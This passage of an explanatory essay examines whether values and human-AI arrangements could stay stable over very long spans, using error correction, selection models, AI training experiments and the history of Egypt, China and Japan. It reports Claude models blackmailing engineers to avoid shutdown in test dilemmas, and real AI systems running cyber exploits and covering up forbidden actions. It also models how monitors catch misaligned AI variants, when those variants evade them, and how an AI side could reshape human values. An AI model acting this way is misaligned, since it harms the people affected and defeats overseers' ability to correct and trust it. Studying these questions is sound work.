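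It isn't clear how much each source of change matters. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the problem of succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites Sandberg's analysis, in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

### How an AI-run institution could keep its aims

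Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI-run institutions could last a long time. They consider a single institution that dominates the world, but either party to an arrangement could use the methods they describe on its own side.

The institution would first need a record of its values detailed enough to settle unforeseen cases. A written record does this poorly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions, such as an emulation of a founder or an AI system that had discussed borderline cases with the founders at length. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

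Digital error correction can keep the record intact. Suppose a computer stores three copies of every bit and compares them once a year, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during the year. If one copy flips, the other two outvote it and the computer repairs it. The bit is lost only if at least two copies flip in the same year. With *p* = 10^−6, the chance of that is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3 × 10^−12,

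so the bit lasts about 330 billion years on average instead of a million. If a mind takes 10^15 bits, three copies aren't enough, because about 3,000 bits would still go wrong every year. With nine copies, the chance that even one bit goes wrong in a billion years is about 1 in 8,000. More efficient codes need much less storage. Voting can protect computation too, if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer.

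The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. A meteorite could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them across the Earth and later across space. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then wipe them out.

Error correction can't prevent drift that comes from a system working properly. To be useful, an AI system has to learn about the world and adjust how it handles new problems. Human aims don't seem to be cleanly separate from the rest of human thinking. If the same is true of an AI system, some of those adjustments may change its aims. The concepts that define its aims can also shift. For example, a system that must protect "persons" will have to decide whether a merged pair of emulations counts as one person or two. Speed adds to the risk, because an AI system that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person gets a thousand years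 of experience every calendar year. A 0.001% chance of drift per year of experience then becomes about 1% per calendar year.

Resets are the main defence against changes in values. The institution could frequently return most working systems to a tested state. In jobs that need long experience, a system that had learned less could supervise one that had learned more. For a novel or important decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needed to know. But even a fresh copy has to learn something about a changed world, and the way its briefing presents the facts could sway it.

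The institution could therefore brief many copies differently and have them vote. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have drifted is about 1 in 3,400. Voting doesn't help against an argument that sways every copy. If there is a 1% chance that the briefing contains such an argument, the risk is at least 1% however many copies vote.

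For that case, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests keeping the argument away from the judges. Weak AI systems could learn to recognize the argument and filter it out, and the institution could choose a safe but second-best option on any question that depended on it. In the extreme, the institution could ban philosophy, or halt all technological and social change. Halting technology too early might leave a civilization stuck on Earth until the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, but after technological maturity a halt would lose almost nothing. Maturity should also make it easier to test AI systems in advance, because they would face fewer unprecedented situations.

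Testing could miss a disloyal system, though, if the system behaved well until it received an input its testers couldn't have produced, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorize. Guarding against this would require close supervision whenever such an input appeared, or tools that reveal a system's aims from its internal workings.

### How confident they are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think they have a solid case that information could be preserved and that a dominant institution could be protected from outside disruption. They are less sure that AI systems could be aligned with the chosen values and kept aligned. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but say they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

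They are most confident that a civilization could stay stable for millions of years if it remained on Earth, since it could simply stagnate. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens, and that the arguments robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These judgements are about whether somebody could build such a society, not how likely anyone is to do so. A civilization that kept exploring and arguing would run a greater risk of instability than a stagnant one.

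### Immortality, designed successors and self-modification

MacAskill adds other ways in which values could persist without an institution to guard them. One is immortality. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Values could also persist by design, since most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's. A dictator whose subjects were designed to approve of the regime wouldn't need to watch them. MacAskill also cites Max Planck's view that science advances as older generations die off, and worries that moral progress may need new minds too.

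The third way is self-modification. A religious zealot might choose to become so certain of the faith that no evidence could change his mind. Some preferences would also last because they include a wish to keep them. Someone who chose to want to obey a teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would have no motive to undo the choice.

These powers could instead make values change faster. People who get bored with their old interests could replace them in an afternoon, and a society that designs its children could change its character in a generation. Immortality doesn't stop people from changing their opinions, and people who lived for thousands of years would have to keep learning to remain useful.

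The parties' values could change for a long time and then settle. Suppose that people who can edit their values usually experiment, but that each year 1% of those still experimenting make a change they will never want to undo. After 500 years, more than 99% of them will have stopped experimenting. An arrangement made in the first century would face an unstable period, then a stable one in which most people held values that nobody could have predicted at the start. If the experimenters had more children or copies than the rest, values might never settle.

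### Values that were never fixed

Hanson argues that human values keep changing, though people often talk about preserving them as if they were fixed. In his account, war and hardship used to put pressure on cultures whose norms served them badly. Wealth, health and peace have weakened that pressure, and norms have been drifting quickly ever since, partly back towards the attitudes of our forager ancestors. He sees little sense in a world government that would protect our shared values from competition, because those values would keep changing anyway. He also doesn't think that human-level AI would directly solve the problem.

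Hanson's account is a broad reading of history that would be hard to test, and his claim that the drift is harmful depends on what one thinks cultures are for. But an arrangement can fail even if the drift is harmless. Part of his explanation would still apply at technological maturity, when people could be richer and safer than ever.

Drift can do damage even when it has no direction. Suppose 70% of people support a treaty, and support moves one percentage point up or down at random each decade. The typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of decades, so it is about 3 points after a century and 20 points after 4,000 years. A 20-point fall would end the majority.

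### What current AI training can and can't fix

Engineers can already shape an AI system's values to some extent, but the results are uneven. In fictional dilemmas, some older versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of extra training on one older version, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime.

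| Extra training | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test, even though the dilemmas in the advice were always the user's rather than the AI's. It also improved the model's behaviour more in a broader audit. The quality of the reasons mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate of harmful choices rose back to 19%.

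Training one model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefits of the constitutional training persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round was also meant to make the model less harmful, so it was a weak test of whether they would last.

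Training directly on cases like the test, however, improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, which suggests that it had not fully taken on the character its developers intended.

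Later work is similarly mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, and also worked on a benchmark the systems hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced an OpenAI result in which training for traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour more widely. The training worked on one open model but had a much weaker effect on others, perhaps because of the quality of their training data.

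Serious misbehaviour still happens outside experiments. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Drift may also be getting harder to notice. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so supervisors who read that reasoning may miss more. Lindsey's team is developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, and *AGI and Lock-in* relies on this kind of tool to check loyalty.

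These experiments mostly test whether values take hold at all, over weeks or months, not whether those values would last for millennia. Even a 1% rate of harmful choices would be far too high for a permanent institution, since it would give a 63% chance of at least one harmful choice over a hundred independent dilemmas.

The difficulty of aligning AI today is weak evidence about how hard it will be at technological maturity. Developers struggle partly because they don't yet understand how training produces a model's aims and have to keep up with competitors. A dominant institution could use slow and wasteful methods, and it wouldn't need AI more capable than humans. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that AI can also do some of the research. But today's successes don't guarantee success with stronger systems. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most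 current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Engineering may also never remove the difficulty, if any mind that can learn can also encounter an argument that changes what it wants.

### If only one side's values are fixed

AI values may prove easier to keep constant than human ones. Engineers can copy, test and reset an AI system. Doing the same to people would be deeply wrong even if it were possible, and it might also be wrong to do it to AI systems if they can suffer. An arrangement could then break down because human values change, even if the AI system's values stay the same.

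Suppose, with invented numbers, that changes in human values carry a 0.08% risk of ending an arrangement each year, and changes in AI values a 0.02% risk. The arrangement would then last 1,000 years on average. If AI values never changed, the average would rise only to 1,250 years.

Humans could come to want more power than an arrangement gives them, or less. A later generation might find it intolerable that its ancestors had signed away the galaxy. Another might trust AI systems so completely that it handed over the off-switch and stopped sending inspectors, and human rule would then end without conflict. AI systems with fixed aims would be predictable, which helps in planning, but appeals to fairness would not move them unless fairness was already among those aims.

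An AI side that wanted the treaty to last might also have a reason to stop people from changing. It could influence what children learn, or encourage parents to choose children who would be content with the terms. The arrangement might then last a very long time because one party had been shaping the other. Anyone who judged the arrangement only by how long it had lasted would miss this, so it matters who controls schools, news and any technology that can alter a brain.

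### Change that the parties endorse

People don't want to prevent every change in their values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. If both sides amend a treaty by a procedure they accepted at the start, neither has been cheated.

The methods for preventing drift can't by themselves distinguish corrupted values from improved ones. A fresh copy of an old mind may reject a new idea because the idea is corrupt or because the copy hasn't yet heard the case for it. If a slave-owning society had stored copies of its leading minds to serve as judges, they might well have classed abolition as drift.

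*AGI and Lock-in* offers some tests for drift. Drift is likely if a system now wants something that plainly contradicts its stated values, or if an earlier version of the system, given a fair summary of the new view, is sure that it breaks a rule the earlier version never wanted broken. It is also likely if the conclusion depends on the order in which the system heard the arguments. This last test suits human reflection best, because it doesn't let people's earlier views block a change. Voting also requires that nobody has manufactured the voters' opinions. A vote held after a century of skilled persuasion by the other side would not serve its purpose, even if it followed the procedure.

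A change in values can break an arrangement even if the parties endorse the change. If careful reflection led everyone to similar values, as some philosophers hope, two parties that kept reflecting would have less to disagree about. If it led them to different values, each could become wiser and yet like the terms less. Cautious parties could settle only a few rules at first, such as a ban on force and on tampering with each other's minds, and leave the rest open for a few centuries while they worked out what they wanted.

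## Whether competition keeps replacing one set of values with another

The values that guide a civilization can change even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose 99% of an AI population gives part of its income to humans and grows by 2% a year, while the other 1% keeps everything and grows by 3%. After 471 years the two groups are the same size, and after 942 years the group that gives nothing makes up 99% of the population. *Selection* is this growth in the share of agents or values that gain resources faster.

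Farming probably spread through competition. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farmers got more food from the same land, raised larger populations and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for territory. The hunter-gatherers had to move, take up farming or die. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have chosen the change. Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

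### Whether selection ends when invention does

New technology can change which values help their holders gain influence. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this cause of change would disappear at technological maturity. But Assadi points out that rapid invention also interrupts selection. A custom that works best with one technology may not have time to spread before the next one makes a different custom work better.

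Suppose that every century a new technology swaps the two growth rates in the opening example. The group that gives nothing then rises from 1% of the population to 2.6% in one century, falls back to 1% in the next, and never takes over. If invention stopped during a century that favoured this group, it would eventually take over. Both arguments can therefore be right, because maturity stops the changes in what selection favours and gives selection enough time to replace one group with another.

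Assadi adds that wealth makes selection look weaker today than it may be later. Rich societies can keep customs that put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. If populations continued to grow after resources stopped growing, income per person could fall back to subsistence, and such customs would be much harder to keep.

### When good values can copy the winning strategy

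Selection replaces values only if some of them make their holders better competitors. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) discussed the possibility that none do. The assumption is named after an argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have one.

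The assumption, when applied to values, is that an agent with good values can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources. A utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would build the same factories and weapons, and the two would differ only in what they eventually used their resources for. Each could then expect to keep roughly the share of resources it started with.

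In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often confuse. In some races, such as a race to reach the same stars first, all the rivals would gain by agreeing to go slower if they could trust each other to keep the agreement.

An agreement can't help if one party wants the race itself. Carlsmith's main example is *locusts*, agents that value only growth and the consumption of resources. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A machine that wanted paperclips would gladly sign a treaty against this because it needs the galaxy's matter, but a locust would have nothing to gain from signing.

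Suppose locusts reinvest everything and grow by 3% a year, while an equally large group spends some of its income on art and people and grows by 2.7%. After 1,000 years the locusts hold 95% of the total. The other group could match them by reinvesting everything until its territory was safe and only then spending on what it cared about. This works if the competition ends before it uses up the resources, but locusts might keep the competition going and use up the resources.

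Carlsmith gives several other reasons why good values might be a handicap:

- Their holders may refuse to lie, steal or exploit others when rivals would.
- They may have to protect biological humans, who are easy to harm.
- They may spend resources on preventing value drift, while their rivals don't care what their successors want.
- Bad values may be easier to persuade people of.
- Careful agents may stop to think while reckless ones act.

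A handicap of this kind could persist after technological maturity. For an arrangement between humans and AI, the most important such handicap is the need to protect humans, because AI systems that honour the arrangement have to spend resources on that protection and systems that break it don't.

Carlsmith concedes that it is a little unfair to test the assumption against any rival he can imagine, since real competition may never produce a pure locust. But he also sees competition pushing in that direction, because agents that come to value power for its own sake may have an advantage over agents that want it for something else. When an audience member objected that markets reward whoever gives people what they want, he replied that markets do so in proportion to what people can pay. Market competition would therefore protect humans only while they have considerable wealth.

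### How much monitoring keeps generous AI systems in the majority

Mohseni adds selection to his bargaining model by letting the AI population contain different variants, each of which grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves humans a share *x*ₐ. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors detect it with probability *q* and then take a fraction σ of its resources. If *z* is the misaligned share of the population, it changes at the rate

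*z*(1 − *z*)(*x*ₐ − σ*q*).

By Proposition 7, misaligned variants spread if they lose less to monitors than aligned variants give to humans (σ*q* < *x*ₐ). If aligned variants leave humans a tenth of their resources and a detected misaligned variant loses half of its own, monitors have to catch more than 20% of misaligned variants to stop them from spreading.

The task is harder if the monitors come from the AI population itself, because detection gets worse as misaligned variants replace the monitors. If detection is *q*₀ when every monitor is aligned, it falls to *q*₀(1 − *z*), and the population has a tipping point at

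*z*† = 1 − *x*ₐ/(σ*q*₀).

With *q*₀ at 40%, this is 1 − 0.1/(0.5 × 0.4), or one half. When 40% of the population is misaligned, monitors catch 24% of misaligned variants, so misaligned variants as a group lose an average of 12% of their resources. That is more than the 10% that aligned variants give away, so the misaligned variants die out. When 60% is misaligned, their average loss is only 8%, so they take over.

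| Detection when all monitors are aligned | Tipping point if aligned variants leave humans 5% | If they leave 10% | If they leave 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | none: misaligned variants always spread | none: misaligned variants always spread |
| 40% | 75% | 50% | none: misaligned variants always spread |
| 80% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |

The more an arrangement gives humans, the more monitoring it needs. Doubling the human share from 10% to 20% without moving the tipping point requires twice as much detection or twice the penalty.

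A population that seems safely below its tipping point could also cross it suddenly. If many AI systems run copies of the same model, one faulty update might raise the misaligned share from 5% to 60% in a day. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they check. With independent monitors there is no tipping point, and any steady detection rate above 20% is enough in the example.

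Maturity could help by stopping detection from getting worse. In one simulation, Mohseni assumes that the detection rate of a fully aligned set of monitors falls from 45% to 8% as AI capability rises from 10 to 100. If the penalty and the tenth for humans stay the same, an aligned population can keep misaligned variants out at the lower capability but not at the higher one. These rates are assumptions, so they don't show whether real capability would level off in time.

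One very caring AI system can't make up for others that care too little. A gift to humans also pleases every other AI that cares about them, so each would rather another AI gave. The most caring systems give the most, so they grow more slowly and come to hold a smaller share of total resources. In Proposition 13, if even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to or below the level that gives humans only the welfare they had before AI.

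All this assumes that variants that keep more resources spread faster. Developers can break that link by retiring misaligned models, and customers can break it by no longer using them. Mohseni counts both as sanctions. Selection would then look more like the breeding of farm animals, where breeders choose which animals reproduce to suit their own aims.

### Bacteria in an unchanging environment

One might naturally expect evolution to run out of improvements if the environment never changes. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist writing two decades earlier might have predicted that laboratory bacteria would reach their maximum fitness after a few thousand generations.

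The microbiologist Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, which began in 1988, suggests otherwise. It follows twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one strain. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations as they grow back. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can revive old bacteria and make them compete with newer ones.

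Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 contests using samples of nine populations from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Average fitness had risen in all nine. The overall gain was 5.1%, compared with 1.3% predicted by a curve with a ceiling and 3.9% by a curve without one. Both curves came from the first 50,000 generations. In the version without a ceiling, fitness relative to the ancestor after *t* generations is

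(1 + 0.00515*t*)^0.095.

This gives 1.72 at 60,000 generations, 2.25 at a million and 4.3 at a billion, so improvement becomes extremely slow but never stops. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* offers two reasons for the slowdown: lineages with different useful mutations compete with each other, and a useful mutation helps less in bacteria already well adapted. The experiment can't rule out a very distant limit, but it shows that selection can continue for tens of thousands of generations in a constant environment.

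In Lenski's experiment with bacteria, newer types generally beat older ones. Hundreds of contests between 21 samples from one population showed no significant exceptions to a simple ranking. Other contests have no overall winner. As Carlsmith points out, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and A can beat B while B beats C and C beats A.

AI systems could get into such a cycle without any new technology. Suppose honest systems that inspect their partners drive out cheats. Once cheats are rare, honest systems that skip the inspections save money and replace the inspectors. Cheats can then return, which makes inspection worthwhile again. An arrangement that depended on inspection might repeatedly work for centuries, fail, and recover.

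The comparison with bacteria is imperfect because selection requires variation. Bacteria vary through mistakes in copying DNA, but *AGI and Lock-in* says that error correction and frequent resets could leave AI systems with very little variation.

On the other hand, AI developers can create new variants deliberately, which could be much faster than waiting for mutations. Lenski's bacteria take about eight years to go through 20,000 generations, while AI systems that replaced themselves every hour would take a little over two years. Even without new variants, selection can act on differences that exist when an arrangement begins, as it does in the opening example. But unlike bacteria, AI systems and humans can see where competition is leading and try to stop it.

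### Three conditions that could stop selection

Assadi considers three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent parties, or a strong advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

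Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are absent, should therefore put the probability at 12.5% or more. Getting it below 1% would require about 79% confidence in each condition. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that humans go extinct or lose control to AI first. The condition must also last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have prevented selection for only a small part of the time that Earth can support life.

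A world government could ban profitable practices that lead to outcomes nobody wants. Bostrom uses the broader term *singleton* for any single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent challenges to its rule, whether it is a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI system. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that a dominant institution with enough loyal AI systems could prevent such challenges with few resources. It might need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space beyond its reach.

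Such an institution could become a permanent tyranny. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, warns that a worldwide totalitarian state would have no freer society outside it for comparison. It could also stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might make it more stable. Selection could continue inside it if its departments or AI systems competed for budgets and promotion. A single institution would replace the balance between humans and AI with one authority, so the outcome for both would depend on who controlled it.

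**Strong coordination** can work without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day so everyone had a turn at the best ones, and watched one another for cheating. Humans and AI systems might similarly agree on limits to growth or copying. Each side could deposit resources that it would lose by breaking the agreement, or the two could build robots together to enforce it.

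Jointly built enforcers are only as reliable as the inspection of their software. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write a warhead-inspection program that looked honest to expert reviewers but helped one side cheat. The winning program could misclassify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Coordination also requires every powerful party to want an agreement, and a locust would never want one.

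**A strong advantage for defenders** lets a group keep customs that make it less competitive, because stronger rivals can't take its land. Distance protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands until farming peoples had ships that could reach them. After technological maturity, no new invention could remove a group's protection in this way if the final technology favoured defenders. But a cruel society would be equally safe, and nobody could rescue its victims. Secure borders also wouldn't stop selection among the people or AI systems inside them.

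### Hanson's case for competition

Hanson, who blames weak selection for the drift in human norms, argues that suppressing competition would do more harm than good. He says the harshest contests have driven most progress: predators evolved larger brains than their prey, war shaped farming societies, and capitalism has shaped industrial ones. If the drift continues, groups such as the Amish, who have many children and keep apart from the rest of society, might replace today's civilization. Hanson thinks the only way to preserve something unusual and valuable, such as open inquiry, is to make it part of a culture that competes well.

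Hanson identifies a real trade-off. An institution that stops selection also removes a check on value drift, so one cause of change could grow as the other shrinks. But competition preserves only values that help their holders compete. If human labour adds almost nothing to output, AI systems that support humans are at a disadvantage unless humans own the systems or can penalize those that stop supporting them. Hanson's remedy would therefore protect an arrangement only if keeping to it was a competitive advantage.

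Carlsmith thinks unlimited competition could plausibly turn out very badly, and that the best futures would include limits on at least its most extreme forms. But he admits that preventing dangerous competitors from arising can mean a frightening amount of control. He also allows that a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because they would need intelligence to build spaceships and might be conscious.

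### Detecting selection under a calm surface

Selection can be hard to detect even after decades. *The stagnation paradox* points out that Lenski's evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone, but outcompete it when the two grow together. An observer who only counted the cells in each flask might conclude that nothing was improving.

Similarly, total output, territory and the number of treaty breaches could all stay constant while one kind of AI system replaced another. A judge should therefore track each kind's share of resources. If a group starts with 1% of resources and grows 0.1% a year faster than the rest, it will have about 1.1% after a century, which is easy to miss, and half after about 4,600 years. The change is easier to see in the ratio of the group's resources to everyone else's, which grows by the same 0.1% every year.

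The judge could also copy Lenski's method by storing AI systems and later making them compete with their successors for the same resources. If newer systems keep winning after technology has stopped advancing, selection or redesign is probably still changing them. The judge would then need to find out whether the winners leave less to humans.

Inspectors could test monitoring before any misaligned system appears by secretly planting systems that break the rules and recording how many the monitors catch. If aligned systems leave humans a tenth of resources, and monitors catch 15% of the planted systems and take half of what each caught system holds, the average penalty is 7.5%. Mohseni's condition implies that misaligned systems would then spread once they appeared, even if the arrangement had never had a known breach.

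## What long-lived societies with little technical change show

Nobody has observed a technologically mature society, but some societies went centuries with little new technology. If new technology is the main cause of political change, rulers in those societies should have lasted unusually long, and most upheavals should have followed an invention or the arrival of a foreign one. Pharaonic Egypt, imperial China and Tokugawa Japan are cases that favor this idea, because all three are famous for lasting.

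Technology in these societies did change, though slowly by modern standards. In a review of a 1969 book about the end of progress, the Caltech scientist Dickerson wrote that most people in 1700, even in Europe, still lived by a kind of peasant farming that an early Neolithic farmer would have recognized. He exaggerated, since iron ploughs and watermills would have been unfamiliar to that farmer, but few people before 1700 saw technology transform their lives.

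### Egypt

Egypt had pharaohs from about 3100 BCE until Alexander the Great conquered it in 332 BCE. In that time Egyptians moved from copper tools to bronze and then iron, and gained horses, chariots and a counterweighted pole for lifting water. Most kept growing grain on land the Nile flooded every summer and giving part of the harvest to the crown or a temple.

About thirty dynasties ruled during those 2,800 years, an average of roughly 90 years each, though some overlapped. Kingship lasted far longer than any dynasty, and even Persian and Macedonian conquerors presented themselves as pharaohs. But central rule broke down three times, in what historians call the intermediate periods. These make up about a quarter of the time from the start of the Old Kingdom, around 2686 BCE, to Alexander's arrival.

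Egypt's Old Kingdom collapsed around 2180 BCE. Provincial governors had made their posts hereditary, a king who had reigned for at least sixty years left a confused succession, and poor Nile floods probably caused famine. Historians disagree about how much each contributed, but none was a new technology.

Around 1650 BCE, kings of foreign origin called the Hyksos took over the Nile delta. Archaeologists have found signs of a gradual process, in which people from the Levant settled in the delta over generations and took control as the Egyptian kings weakened. In an older account, the Hyksos instead overran Egypt in chariots the Egyptians had never seen. Chariots may have mattered more a century later, when southern kings who had adopted them drove the Hyksos out.

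The last and longest breakdown ran from about 1069 to 664 BCE. It began with high priests at Thebes governing the south while kings ruled the north. Men of Libyan descent took the throne, then Nubians, and finally the Assyrians invaded. The Assyrians' iron weapons may have helped them, but Egypt had already been divided for centuries.

### Imperial China

China is a weaker example of static technology. Between its unification in 221 BCE and the last emperor's abdication in 1912, Chinese inventors developed paper, printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. Farmers took up faster-ripening rice and later American crops such as maize.

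Emperors ruled through appointed officials for most of those 2,132 years, but rival states divided China for about a third of them. Individual dynasties lasted at most around 300 years, according to Washington State University. The Tang lasted 289 years, the Ming 276 and the Qing 268.

Individual emperors' reigns were much shorter. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that reigns ended at a constant rate throughout the imperial period, with a half-life of 10 years. An emperor who had ruled for thirty years was as likely to be gone within the next ten years as one who had just taken the throne.

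Dynasties usually ended in rebellion, invasion or both. Huang Chao, who had failed the examinations for government office, led a revolt in the 870s from which the Tang never recovered. The Mongols conquered the Song in 1279, and Chinese rebels drove the Mongols out in 1368. In 1644, after years of drought and famine, a rebel army took Beijing from the Ming, and Manchu invaders then took it from the rebels and founded the Qing.

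The Mongol conquest counts especially strongly against the idea that upheavals need new technology. The historian Bret Devereaux points out in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021) that the horses and bows behind the steppe way of war had existed for at least two thousand years when Temujin, the future Chinggis Khan, was born. China had also been politically divided many times before, and the steppe nearly always was. Devereaux thinks the difference was Temujin himself, who broke up the old clans and promoted people on merit. His closest rival, Jamukha, was committed to the old hierarchy and could not have built the same empire. If Devereaux is right, a society can lose its independence after two millennia with the same weapons because somebody finds a better way to organize the people who use them.

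Clever organizers can succeed with methods that everyone already knows, if circumstances or personality let them do what others couldn't. So someone like Temujin might still reorganize a mature society, even if his own reforms were a social invention and a mature society would already know every useful form of organization.

### Tokugawa Japan

Japan comes closest to a deliberate experiment. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, Japanese smiths soon copied them, and armies used them in large numbers in the civil wars that followed. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. In the 1630s his successors banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and expelled the Portuguese. After that, the only Europeans allowed in were Dutch traders, who were confined to a small island at Nagasaki.

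Japan's shogunate licensed gunsmiths and concentrated them in a few places, but regional lords kept arsenals and farmers used guns to scare animals off their crops. *AGI and Lock-in*, drawing on the geographer Jared Diamond, overstates the restrictions when it describes Japan as having almost completely suppressed the use of guns. The guns stopped improving, though, and in 1850 most were still matchlocks much like those of 1600. Other technology advanced. Farmers adopted better threshing tools and bought fertilizer made from dried fish, and scholars learned Western medicine from Dutch books.

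The Tokugawa family ruled Japan for 265 years, with no major war between 1638 and the 1860s. Control of guns was part of the reason, but so was a rule that regional lords live in the capital every other year and keep their wives and heirs there permanently. A lord who rebelled would put his family in danger, which made his promise of loyalty easier to believe. Running two households also left lords less money for armies.

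In July 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry, including two steam-powered warships, arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate could not defeat it, so it signed a treaty in 1854 and made wider concessions in 1858. Two regional domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, bought Western rifles, allied against the shogunate and overthrew it in 1868, less than fifteen years after Perry arrived.

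This is the best historical evidence for the stabilizing argument, since a regime that had frozen its weapons lasted until better ones arrived from outside. But the regime had other weaknesses. Many samurai were in debt, famine struck in the 1830s, and in 1837 a former police official led an uprising in Osaka. Foreign weapons gave the lords of Satsuma and Chōshū an opportunity, but their domains had been hostile to the Tokugawa for more than 250 years, since their predecessors were on the losing side in 1600.

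### Who ruled, and how

| Society | Ruling family | Form of government | Social order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | About 90 years on average | Kingship for 2,800 years, with three breakdowns | Farmers supported the crown and temples throughout |
| China | Rarely more than 300 years | Emperor and officials for 2,132 years, with the country divided for a third of them | Aristocratic clans led until about 900, then landowners who had passed state examinations |
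| Japan | 265 years | Shoguns for nearly 700 years, with gaps | Hereditary ranks for less than 300 years |

Rulers fell far more often than systems of rule. When one Chinese dynasty replaced another, most farmers went on paying taxes to an emperor's officials. If humans came to be ruled by AI systems, one group of AI systems might similarly replace another many times without giving humans any more power. A treaty between two parties that both hold power looks more like the balance between the shogun and his lords. That balance depended on particular families and hostages, and it collapsed quickly once one side could get outside help.

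### How long states last

In 2011 Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, using dates compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. The empires lasted about 220 years on average. The share that survived to a given age fell roughly exponentially with age, as it would if every empire had the same chance of ending each year, whatever its age.

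At that rate, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is e^(−1000/220), or about 1%. To have a 90% chance, an empire would need a hazard rate about 43 times lower.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, with a standard deviation of 310 years. In an exponential distribution, these two figures would be equal. A statistical test found no significant departure from that distribution, but Ciliberti estimated the distribution's average from the same data, which makes the test easier to pass. An exponential distribution with this average predicts that about 3.5% of empires, or roughly six of the 168, would last a millennium. The five longest-lived empires in the data all lasted that long.

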